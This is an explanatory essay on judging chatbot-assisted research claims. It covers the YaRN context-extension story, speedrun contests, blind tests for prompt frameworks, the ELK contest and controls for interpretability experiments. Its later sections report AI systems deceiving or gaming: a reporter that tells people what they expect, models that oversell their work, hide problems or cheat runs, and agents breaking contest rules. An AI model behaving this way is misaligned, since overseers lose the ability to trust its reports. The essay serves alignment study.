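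| Update rule | An instruction to identify the missing or malformed symbol, with no procedure for doing so |

The two gaps are in the part that would make the system improve. Two programmers could fill them in quite different ways, and the text gives no way to tell which had built the right system. The loop from "experience" to "generalization" therefore doesn't define a specific computation. The easiest workaround would be to ask a language model to write the missing note, but then the language model would be doing the generalizing.

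A claim of compression should state how much shorter the new version is and how much of the original a reader can recover from it. klietus promises "higher generality with fewer tokens" (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes), but the post's main example isn't compression by either measure. The list of seventeen kinds of stagnation has about 210 words. The symbol that replaces it has about as many in its descriptions alone, and its field labels, codes and links make it longer than the list. It also leaves out some of the list.

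klietus may mean something closer to abstraction, finding one pattern in many cases. That would need a different measurement, such as whether people who have read the symbol are better at recognising new cases of stagnation than people who have read a plain summary.

Replacing the special terms with ordinary words makes the text much easier to judge. A "symbol" is a note, a "triad" is a label made of three glyphs, and "symbolic catalog mutation" means adding notes to the collection. The seven-step alignment procedure is then roughly this: collect test cases, let the model try them with the existing notes, see where it fails, write notes to cover the gaps, add them, and publish the results. This is sensible, and a company might maintain the help pages behind its customer-service chatbot in the same way. The remaining claim, that a language model gives better answers when people keep improving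 the notes it receives, is plausible but has little to do with AGI.

The closest earlier work is ordinary retrieval. To this, klietus mostly adds a format for the notes, especially the triads, which are meant to reveal a "deep structure" that unrelated subjects share. Saving a paragraph to a database takes less than a second in any format, so the claim that the process is "orders of magnitude faster than model training" is true of any note.

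The post doesn't name a result that would count against it, but it implies at least two testable predictions. If triads matter, removing them should make the notes the system retrieves less useful. If symbols carry knowledge between subjects, medical notes written in symbols should help with legal questions more than the same notes in plain English. If the plain notes work equally well, the symbolic format adds nothing. After choosing the questions and a way to score the answers, a programmer could run both comparisons in a weekend.

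### A design in three lines of code

A much shorter forum post can pass the same tests. In 2023 the Reddit user bloc97 published *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size* in a community for people who run language models on their own computers. LLaMA, a model from Meta, had a context window of about 2,000 tokens. The post described how to make the window several times longer without retraining the model.

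The method concerns *position embeddings*, the numbers through which a transformer keeps track of word order. The step that compares words with one another would otherwise have no direct information about which came first, and "dog bites man" would look much like "man bites dog". LLaMA uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE). The model represents each token, for the purpose of comparison, as a list of *d* numbers. RoPE treats these as *d*/2 pairs, and each pair works like the hand of a clock. For every step along the text, hand number *i* turns by an angle of

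θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

where *i* runs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1 and the base *b* is normally 10,000. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, and that depends on how far apart they are. The fast hands separate close neighbours, while the slow ones separate distant parts of the text.

With *d* = 128, the slowest hand needs about 54,400 tokens for a full turn. During training on texts of 2,048 tokens, it covers less than 4 percent of the circle. In a text four times as long, it reaches angles that did not occur in training, and the model's predictions become much worse.

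A blogger called kaiokendev and a team at Meta had each found a remedy, linear interpolation. It divides every position by the stretch factor *s*, so that a longer text fits into the range used in training. But this slows all the hands equally. With *s* = 4, the fastest hand moves 14 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57, which makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart.

bloc97 changed the base instead, so that the slow hands slow down more than the fast ones. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, later wrote out the derivation. The fastest hand has *i* = 0 and turns by one radian per token whatever the base is, so it stays as it was. The slowest should slow down by exactly *s*. Its speed is b^(−(d−2)/d), so the new base b′ must satisfy

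b′^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d)

and raising both sides to the power d/(d−2) gives

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

For *b* = 10,000, *s* = 4 and *d* = 128, the exponent is 128/126, or about 1.016. Four to that power is about 4.09, so the new base is about 40,900. The effect on three of the 64 hands is as follows.

| Hand | Tokens per full turn, original | With linear interpolation | With the new base |
|---|---|---|---|
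| Fastest (i = 0) | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Middle (i = 32) | 628 | 2,510 | 1,270 |
| Slowest (i = 63) | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

The post passes the reading tests quickly. The specification is three changed lines of code. bloc97 named the two earlier versions of interpolation and explained that the new one changes the base instead of the scale. The post also contains a prediction that could fail, namely that a model with the new base should have lower *perplexity* on long texts than one with linear interpolation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. bloc97 measured it on 40 prompts of more than 12,000 tokens each and published a graph and a notebook with the code.

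Other people could confirm this or find a mistake within days, because the method required no training, the test documents were public, and anyone who could run LLaMA could change three lines of code and compare two numbers.

The post also contained weaker evidence. bloc97 gave a LLaMA-based chatbot a research paper of about 6,200 tokens, asked questions about it and thought it "fared pretty well". When asked how much smaller a certain mathematical bound becomes under interpolation, the chatbot gave a garbled expression close to 2, but the post itself mentions a factor of about 600. An enthusiastic reader can easily overlook an error like that in a fluent answer. The perplexity graph was stronger evidence because it did not depend on anyone's impression.

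### What happened to the Reddit method

bloc97 wrote that the formula had come together "during lunch", and that there had been no time or money to test fine-tuning, a short period of further training on long texts. The post guessed that fine-tuning would improve the results further. But EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, later described a mixed record: the method beat linear interpolation without fine-tuning and did worse after it.

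Peng and colleagues attribute the weakness to hands that the new base doesn't slow down enough. Hand number 50, for example, covers about 24 percent of the circle in training. With the new base and a text four times as long, it reaches about 33 percent, which again includes angles that didn't occur in training. This also made the nominal stretch factor unreliable. bloc97 had needed to set it to 8 to match linear interpolation at 4. The Reddit method wasn't always worse after fine-tuning, though. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA with each method, the Reddit method scored higher than linear interpolation on three of four general benchmarks.

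A repair soon appeared on GitHub as a proposed code change that leaves the fast hands alone, slows the slowest ones by the full factor and blends the two treatments in between. *YaRN*, whose first author, Bowen Peng, is bloc97, combines this repair with a small adjustment to how sharply the model focuses on particular tokens. By the time the paper came out in September 2023, Meta's Code Llama already used a larger base, set manually to one million. The Chinese model Qwen 7B used a variant that adapts to the length of the text. *YaRN* appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. *LongRoPE2* (2025) still lists the Reddit method among the standard approaches and cites it under the name of the Reddit community.

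Research has since moved on to other ideas. For example, Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* treats position embeddings as necessary during training but not afterwards. The Reddit method was a useful improvement with a known flaw, and the post never presented it as more than that. The case shows that good research can start on a forum, without a lab behind it. But bloc97 knew the relevant theory, so the case is weak evidence about authors who don't know the field.

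### What a small run needs

A fair comparison gives the new design and the baseline the same data, computing time and effort in choosing settings. Otherwise the new design may score better only because it trained for longer or because its author spent a month adjusting it.

It also has to repeat the training with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the weights a network starts with. The same design gets slightly different scores with different seeds. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a recent example in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up a training program. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

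An ablation then shows which part of a design causes the gain. Peng and colleagues compared four ways of extending LLaMA's context with equal training, including the GitHub repair with and without their own adjustment. The adjustment consistently lowered perplexity, but on the four general benchmarks it raised two scores and lowered the other two. A reader who saw only the complete method compared with the oldest baseline would have credited the adjustment with much of the gain that came from the repair.

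Ablations also reveal parts that do nothing. In one public training program, the compiled code had ignored a setting called "window_size" for months before an AI agent noticed, according to METR (2026). Many skilled people had worked on that program. Someone who had a chatbot write a larger system is even less likely to notice that the "ethics module" doesn't affect the output, unless they switch it off and compare the results.

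One commenter on eggsyntax's post builds AI research agents and always tells them to assume that a surprising result means there is a bug, and to keep looking until they find it. The same instruction suits people who believe they have a breakthrough, because they are claiming a very surprising result.

### Training contests as a cheap test bed

Someone with a new idea for training a network can compare it fairly with existing methods in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). In the main track, the model has 124 million adjustable numbers and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. The target comes from a reproduction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that took 45 minutes to train.

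Contestants may change almost anything, including the architecture. They may not alter the stream of training and test text, or use certain compiler settings that save seconds of training but add half an hour of preparation. Jordan applies the rules even to interesting entries. One contestant reached 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by splitting the text into tokens differently, but Jordan describes that run separately and doesn't count it as a record.

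To claim a record, contestants must also submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that their average loss is 3.28 or lower. Suppose a method averages 3.278 and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.002. With four runs, p is about 0.07 and the entry fails, but with ten runs and the same average, p is about 0.006 and it passes. Someone could still try a hundred useless variations and submit the lucky one, but all the code is public and the next contestant has to build on it, so a false record is likely to be discovered.

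The contest is cheap to enter. In March 2026 the record run took 1.43 minutes on eight processors, or about 11 processor-minutes. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor, one run costs less than 60 cents, and comparing ten runs with a new idea to ten without it costs about $11. Setting up the machine and compiling the code take longer than the training.

METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with the method in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). It looks up n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, to give the model hints about what comes next. An earlier record on Brunborg's list used a version of YaRN, which saved about 3.6 seconds. The idea behind YaRN, which began on Reddit, had thus passed another test,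 with different people and a different model.

METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of earlier work contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup. So most of the gain came from work that would not count as a breakthrough. Even a 1 percent gain in speed took people 16 hours, by METR's very rough estimate, and two of the most active contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed.

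Success in the speedrun doesn't show that a method works for large models. Leading models are at least a thousand times bigger, and some tricks help only small ones. Jordan accepts this and considers some of the contest's techniques unlikely to scale. To partly address the problem, Jordan enlarged the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion weights, and it matched the larger GPT-2 on one benchmark for $233 instead of $576. The best evidence of transfer is Muon, a rule for updating weights. It was one of the contest's first records, and developers later used it in large Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR considers it the contest's only breakthrough.

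*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, adds that contestants exploit peculiarities of the benchmark. Any record set with one small model and one collection of text, including the latest, may depend on such peculiarities. A table of hints may help a tiny model a great deal but a large one hardly at all, and only a larger run can show whether the benefit carries over. AI agents also need watching. When Prime Intellect had agents work on a related track, its staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes because the agents were breaking the rules.

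Other contests work similarly. *Record submissions*, the entry rules for OpenAI's Parameter Golf, allows ten minutes of training and ten of evaluation on eight H100s, and requires a new record to beat the leader's loss by at least 0.005. An author who claims a better way to train language models can therefore test it for the price of a meal. A failed entry wouldn't prove that the idea is useless at every scale, but it would leave the author without a reason to announce a breakthrough.

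### A fair test for a prompt-level system

Most chat-generated "architectures" are prompt-level systems, which can't be tested that way because they don't train anything. The chatbot's answers can be compared with and without the added text, but this test is too easy to pass, since almost any page of sensible instructions will change the answers and improve some of them. The test therefore also needs a third version, in which the chatbot receives an ordinary prompt of the same length, written in good faith and in plain language for the same tasks. If the "recursive" framework beats the plain chatbot but only equals the ordinary prompt, the benefit comes from having instructions, and the theory behind them adds nothing.

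A workable procedure has these steps:

1. Write down what the system should improve, for example accuracy on logic problems or consistency between sessions, and how large an improvement would matter.
2. Have another person choose 100 questions that the author never used while developing the system.
3. Put each question to all three versions in a new chat, with memory switched off and with the same model and settings. Repeat each question a few times, because a chatbot's answers vary.
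4. Remove anything that reveals which version wrote an answer, including the system's special vocabulary, and shuffle the answers.
5. Score them against an answer key. Where there is none, ask people who don't know which version is which to choose the better answer.
6. Only then look up which answer came from which version, and report all the results.

Blinding is especially important here because answers from these systems tend to contain words such as "coherence" and "resonance", so a judge who likes or dislikes the theory will recognise them at once. If those words can't be removed from the answers, using tasks with a single correct answer avoids the problem.

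Suppose that the system and the ordinary prompt do equally well on 70 of the 100 questions. If they were equally good overall, each would win about half of the remaining 30. The system would have to win at least 21 of those to provide good evidence that it is better, because a split that lopsided comes up by luck less than 5 percent of the time. Twenty wins to ten would not be enough, although an author who had spent months on the system might well find it convincing.

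To test whether the new terms matter, a fourth version can keep the same instructions but replace those terms with ordinary words. For klietus's system, that would mean the same notes without glyphs or triads. The whole test would perhaps take a few days and cost a modest amount in model fees. It can't show that a system is AGI, but it can rule out the claim that a framework is a new kind of intelligence if the framework does no better than an ordinary page of instructions.

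### Does every claim need an experiment?

In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, eggsyntax recommends a quick check by a fresh chatbot, followed by an experiment. To qualify as science, eggsyntax argues, an idea outside pure mathematics needs a specific, testable and quantitative hypothesis, and an experiment that could show it to be false. Whoever proposes the idea should *preregister* the prediction and the planned analysis, which means publishing a dated copy before collecting any data. The Open Science Framework, a website for researchers, offers this for free. The experiment should focus on predictions that other theories don't make and use the simplest adequate statistics. If it would be too expensive, the proposer can narrow the hypothesis until testing it is affordable.

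Authors whose ideas survive should then write the shortest and simplest account they can, with links to the preregistration, raw data and analysis. eggsyntax allows them one sentence on why the result is interesting and important. Researchers already receive a great many claims, and long passages about a discovery's importance make them less likely to take the discovery seriously.

The commenter Charlie Steiner called the demand for an experiment the weakest part of the essay. Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments and fit curves to existing data. A simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the current one is a contribution, even though no experiment could distinguish the two. Someone can propose an experiment for others to carry out, and someone who guesses the right cause without any numbers may have done important work. Steiner also worried that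 readers would see the demand as an unrealistic standard meant only to defeat them, and thought the essay should instead ask whether authors know the state of the art and have worked hard to make their idea useful to other scientists. Steiner conceded that for most chatbot-assisted claims this work would look much like what eggsyntax asks for, and that many people who had scoffed at an outsider will listen to one who does it.

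eggsyntax agreed with most of this and kept the rule anyway. The post had to be short, and many of the claims it addresses are vague descriptions that couldn't produce a prediction at all. If it said that experiments are sometimes unnecessary, readers who had been fooled would assume that theirs was such a case. eggsyntax asked for suggestions on how to avoid discouraging good work without offering that way out.

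Another commenter objected that a prediction can be testable and new to the literature but still worthless, such as "There are 20 people in this classroom." The commenter argued that a finding also has to matter to a field, and that many of LessWrong's rejected posts never say what problem they solve. eggsyntax considered importance too subjective for a first check and wanted mainly to catch errors that any scientist would recognise.

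Steiner's exceptions rarely apply to AI designs. Someone who announces a better architecture is claiming that a program will do something better, and another commenter pointed out that anyone who believes they have a faster sorting algorithm can just run it. An untested design can still be worthwhile if its author presents it as a proposal.

Preregistering a dated prediction protects readers against an author who tries many analyses and reports the best one. This matters most when repeating the work would be slow or expensive, or when the result depends on human judges, as it often does with prompt-level systems. bloc97 didn't preregister anything, but the Reddit post was still convincing because any reader could repeat the measurement on documents they chose.

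## How should a proposal for making AI safe be judged when no benchmark exists?

Some proposals for making AI safe can be tested on an existing benchmark. MASK, a public benchmark for deception, can test a claim to have made a chatbot more honest, and HarmBench can test a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). In August 2026, Anthropic contrasted these benchmarks with alignment tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Anyone who claims to have solved alignment as a whole is claiming to have solved those tasks too, and a benchmark score can't confirm that.

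### Why safety is harder to check than performance

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. The easiest kind to check is research that tries to improve a number, such as the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun. In normal science, people check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they mostly have to rely on thinking, as philosophers do, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way. A lot of alignment research is normal science, such as testing whether a current model lies under pressure, but using the results to make claims about far more capable systems is usually conceptual.

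*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and signals inside the network, and have to judge what the results imply about the system they care about. In most sciences, later work corrects mistaken judgements. Physicists long believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, they may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

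A method may also work only because today's models are weak. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", since models aren't really superhuman yet. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning, which makes misbehaviour easier to catch. A proposal that relies on this reasoning could fail with a model that doesn't write its intentions down.

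Researchers also use the central terms differently. Bowkis and colleagues say an AI is *scheming* if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Others use the word only for an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later. "Aligned" is unclear too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research calls models of the same period pretty misaligned because they oversell their work and hide problems. The two researchers may partly be describing different things.

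They would probably also judge progress differently. In the subtitle of his essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". A reader who shares that view will count a method that makes current models behave better as progress, while one who expects the main difficulty to appear only with superhuman systems may see the same result as nearly irrelevant. Reviewers can't settle this disagreement for each submission, but they can ask the author whether the proposal is meant to improve current models or to address the difficulty expected with superhuman ones.

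### The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, tried a way of judging proposals that requires neither a dangerous AI nor an experiment. In January and February 2022, it offered prizes for solutions to *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of training a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it has the information needed to answer them.

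Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a camera films the room. One network, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show. If a thief puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor's internal state may encode that the diamond is gone, while people watching the video still see the diamond. A second network, the *reporter*, takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

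Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out, while the *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and in those cases people can't grade the answers correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks a human simulator whether it is now completely honest. It calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe and answers yes. Sycophancy in chatbots has a similar origin.

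Each entrant proposed a way to train the reporter, and the Alignment Research Center looked for a *counterexample*, a specific way the world could be in which that training would produce a human simulator. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the difficulties that a proposal had to overcome. For example, direct translation might take far more computation than simulating a person, and a thief might leave no trace that people could detect. The center also warned entrants about a general strategy for finding counterexamples, called "get what you train for", which is to assume that the model does whatever scores best and check whether that is what the designer wanted.

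In the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest, a proposal could win a prize without solving the problem. It only had to handle all the published counterexamples, so that the center needed a new one to defeat it. The center awarded $70,000 to eight people from a first batch of 30 proposals by 25 people (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). By the end, it had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. About one proposal in six won a prize. The rules had allowed up to $50,000 for an especially promising or original idea, but no prize exceeded $20,000.

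The center received more good submissions than it expected, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to its staff. But most explored approaches the staff had already considered. People who work independently on a hard problem often arrive at the same ideas, so an outsider's proposal can be intelligent without adding anything new. These entrants also had the advantage of an exact problem and a list of known failures. Bloom's website gave amateurs working on the Erdős problems a similar advantage.

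In the discussion of the results, the researcher Mark Xu put the chance of a full solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps one in three. The Alignment Research Center later published a paper on "the presumption of independence", roughly, estimating a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection, and called this problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In 2023 it offered prizes for two exact mathematical problems about filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers. *Matrix completion prize results* (paulfchristiano, 2023) reports that nobody solved either completely and that the center gave three partial prizes of $500. In August 2026, Anthropic still named ELK among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

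### A proposal and its counterexample

One group of entrants started from a thief who puts the screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt. The first attempt takes one second, the second takes half a second, the third a quarter, and so on. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and happens entirely between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone in all ten cases. The human simulator's answer is the same for the first nine but suddenly changes in the tenth, because a viewer would notice nothing.

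This suggests penalising a reporter if its answer changes a lot when the world has changed only a little. Nobody can measure the change in the world directly, so the proposal measures the change in the predictor's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes its input. If *z* and *z′* are the activations in two cases and *R* is the reporter's answer (1 for "the diamond is there", 0 for "it is gone"), one simple version of the penalty is

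|R(z) − R(z′)|, for pairs in which z and z′ are close

For the ninth and tenth thefts, the direct translator pays 0 and the human simulator pays 1, so training favours the honest reporter.

The counterexample is a predictor that stores what it knows as sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one word, so their activations may be close even though the sentences describe opposite situations. If the video looks the same in both cases, the penalty has the opposite of its intended effect.

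| Pair of cases | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth and tenth thefts | Gone, gone (penalty 0) | Gone, there (penalty 1) | Direct translator |
| Two sentences that differ by "not", with the same video | There, gone (penalty 1) | There, there (penalty 0) | Human simulator |

An obvious fix is to make the predictor represent the world more smoothly. The center replied that the world isn't always smooth, because a slight change in a ball's momentum may put it in a completely different place a few seconds later. Its staff had found no definition of smoothness that reliably favoured the honest reporter, though they didn't prove that none exists.

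This is much more useful to an author than a rejection for relying on a chatbot, because it identifies which assumption failed. The author can then try to replace the assumption that similar activations mean similar situations.

The method still involves judgement. The center acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy decisions and had applied slightly inconsistent standards in the two halves of the contest. Even experienced reviewers couldn't reliably evaluate an idea until they knew exactly what it was. When one entrant argued in the comments that the center had misread a proposal, a member of the center replied by setting out in a few steps how they had understood it, describing how that version would fail, and asking for pseudocode (a program written in informal notation) if the entrant had meant something else.

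A counterexample also shows only that a method can fail, and the center said that such situations might or might not come up in practice. Another commenter thought it was a mistake to demand a solution for every possible model, because this ruled out the most promising approaches, which rely on models having a particular structure. A reviewer should therefore say how likely the failure scenario seems. If the predictor doesn't store its knowledge in anything like sentences, the smoothness penalty might help.

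### Four questions for a reviewer

The contest suggests four questions that a reviewer can ask about almost any safety proposal:

1. Which failure does it prevent? The answer should name a kind of system, a situation and a harmful action.
2. By what causal path? Each step from the proposed change to the safer behaviour should be something that could be false.
3. What would a capable system do against it? The reviewer looks for the cheapest way to satisfy the rule without doing what its author wants.
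4. Which existing proposal does it reduce to, once ordinary words replace the new terms?

The lawful-recursive prototype from OpenAI's forum, for example, is meant to make a chatbot's ethics consistent through a set of fixed rules. It seems to address the problem of a chatbot giving different moral answers in different sessions. The causal path is weak, because a prompt can't enforce its own rules. A capable system could cite every rule in its reasoning and then do something else, as the human simulator does when it says what people expect to hear. So the proposal amounts to giving a chatbot written rules, which companies already do. These particular rules may still produce more consistent answers than an ordinary list, and the blind comparison for prompt-level systems can test that.

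For the last question, a reviewer can start with the center's summary of the contest, which groups about 90 percent of the submissions by the counterexamples that defeat them. One recurring idea was to train several reporters and trust what they agree on. This only helps if some of them are already honest. If training favours human simulators, those will also agree with one another. The same objection applies to having several chatbots vote on what is true. Other entrants wanted to add more cameras, which a capable thief might also fool, or to train the reporter in simulated worlds where people know the truth, although the reporter might not stay honest in the real world.

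Authors don't need a finished theory to answer these questions. The contest rules allowed a broad, informal idea if it came with one specific version that the staff could understand precisely. One such version is a reasonable minimum for a forum post too.

### Experiments on a model's internals

LessWrong's moderators have disagreed about submissions that report experiments instead of arguments. Typically, the author finds a *direction* in a model's activations, a pattern that seems to go with a concept such as honesty, and then tests whether adding that pattern while the model is running changes its answers, a method called *steering*. A chatbot can write the code for such an experiment in minutes, but the result means little without controls.

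| Control | What the experimenter does | Other explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Adds a random pattern of the same strength | Any disturbance would have had this effect |
| Untrained model | Repeats the analysis on a network with random weights | The method finds patterns in anything |
| Other prompts | Makes the same change while asking unrelated questions | The change shifts answers in general |
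| Held-out data | Tests the pattern on examples that played no part in finding it | The pattern fits accidents of the sample |

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) show how completely a striking result can disappear. They studied whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, can notice changes to its own internal state. While the model processed a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", they added the pattern for an unrelated concept to that state. They then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, and compared its scores for YES and NO.

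Without an injection, the model's score strongly favored NO. The team counted a detection whenever the injection moved the score towards YES. With the strongest injection in the first layer, this happened 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. That figure alone might lead a reader to conclude that the model can observe its own thoughts.

For the control, the team made the same injections but asked factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" In the model's raw scores, YES gained 3.22 points over NO on these questions and 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts, which multiplies the odds of a YES by about 25 and 24. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The injection pushed the model towards YES whatever the question, so the 97.3 percent was not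 evidence of introspection.

Hahami and colleagues then designed tasks where a general push towards YES wouldn't help. When they injected a pattern into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model answered correctly up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. It also often identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. These results supported a narrower claim than the one the control had eliminated, and both abilities were limited to injections in the early layers.

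The same control gives different results on other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the work that inspired the experiment, found no general shift towards "yes" in the much larger Claude Opus 4.1. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found almost no shift in the Qwen and Llama models it tested, but *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that the shift fully explained apparent detection in small models. Authors therefore need to run the control on their own model.

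The random-direction control can support a result as well as undermine it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the effect almost vanished when random noise of equal strength replaced the injected concept's pattern, so disturbance alone didn't cause the effect. But injections also changed the answers to confusing factual questions, in some conditions more than the answers about introspection, and the paper acknowledges that its controls are not conclusive.

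A partly random method can also score almost as well as a fully trained one. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, which researchers try to label with concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built versions in which important parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about as good at changing specific facts in a model's output. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

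Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. In many settings, sparse autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on a trained transformer and on one with random weights, which has learned nothing. An author who reports an "honesty feature" with a high score should check whether an untrained model seems to have one too.

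*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. If someone tests 1,000 unrelated patterns at the usual 5 percent level, about 50 will look significant by chance. A chatbot that runs hundreds of analyses overnight can easily produce false findings in the same way.

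Testing on held-out data catches many of these accidents. A simple classifier with more adjustable numbers than examples can usually sort the examples perfectly even if their labels were assigned by coin toss, but it will do no better than chance on new ones. But held-out data are not always enough. The *Dead Salmons* experiment used sentences from film reviews and a language model with random weights, and a classifier could still partly tell positive from negative reviews on held-out sentences. Even a random network receives different words as different numbers, so some information about the words survives. A classifier's success on held-out data therefore doesn't show that a network understands sentiment, and only the comparison with an untrained model reveals this.

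These controls rarely take much more work than the original experiment. Hahami and colleagues needed only new questions, and an untrained model is the same program with random weights. If an author has spent months on a project without running these controls, a reviewer can reasonably ask for them before reading further.

### Can experts recognise bad alignment research?

There seems to be no published study of how often experts accept flawed AI-written alignment research, so the argument rests on experience from similar cases.

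Some evidence suggests that people can judge such proposals without a benchmark. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike argued that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Carlsmith is optimistic about experimental alignment work, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science, but less optimistic about conceptual work. In the 2022 contest, a small team found specific weaknesses in most of the main families of proposals within weeks, and the researchers who graded two AI-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues rejected both. But people wrote the contest entries, and the judges in both cases had already spent a long time on the same question, which few forum moderators have done.

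Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to spot than those in human work. Training a model on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Models also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and a reviewer may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The experiment could run without errors and still measure only how the model behaves when it has that information.

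The Redwood Research essay reports something similar from work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher found that on tasks that are hard to check, the appearance of AI output was improving faster than its substance. Projects seemed to go well, but much less had worked than first appeared. Runs in which the model cheated could look better than honest ones, and misleading write-ups sometimes convinced a second AI reviewing them. These are one person's impressions of models that companies have since replaced. The researcher thought it about 70 percent likely that these problems would shrink greatly within a year, but expected similar ones to remain where even experts disagree about the right answer.

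AI reviewers are open to the same kind of persuasion. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) found in *Tampered ML* that leading models tend to favour flawed research designs that look more specific or conventional.

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth on a failure that could happen without anyone intending harm. A company asks an early, useful AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and the AI produces a solution that looks fine at first glance. The company can't safely build a superintelligence to test the solution, so it goes ahead with it and discovers the error too late.

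More evidence doesn't necessarily reduce this risk. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50 percent estimate that a system is scheming, then reads ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work and are worthless if it is wrong. If the reviewer still sees a 10 percent chance that it is wrong, the probability falls only to about 5 percent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI-written research is especially likely to share hidden assumptions, because the agents writing it have the same weights and training.

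The optimistic and pessimistic views are mostly about different kinds of proposals. An expert can dismiss a proposal with undefined terms and no causal path in a few minutes, however well it reads. The danger comes from work that answers the four questions, includes real experiments and is wrong in a way that its readers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring that danger directly by having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, try to find them.

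## Can another language model do the first check?

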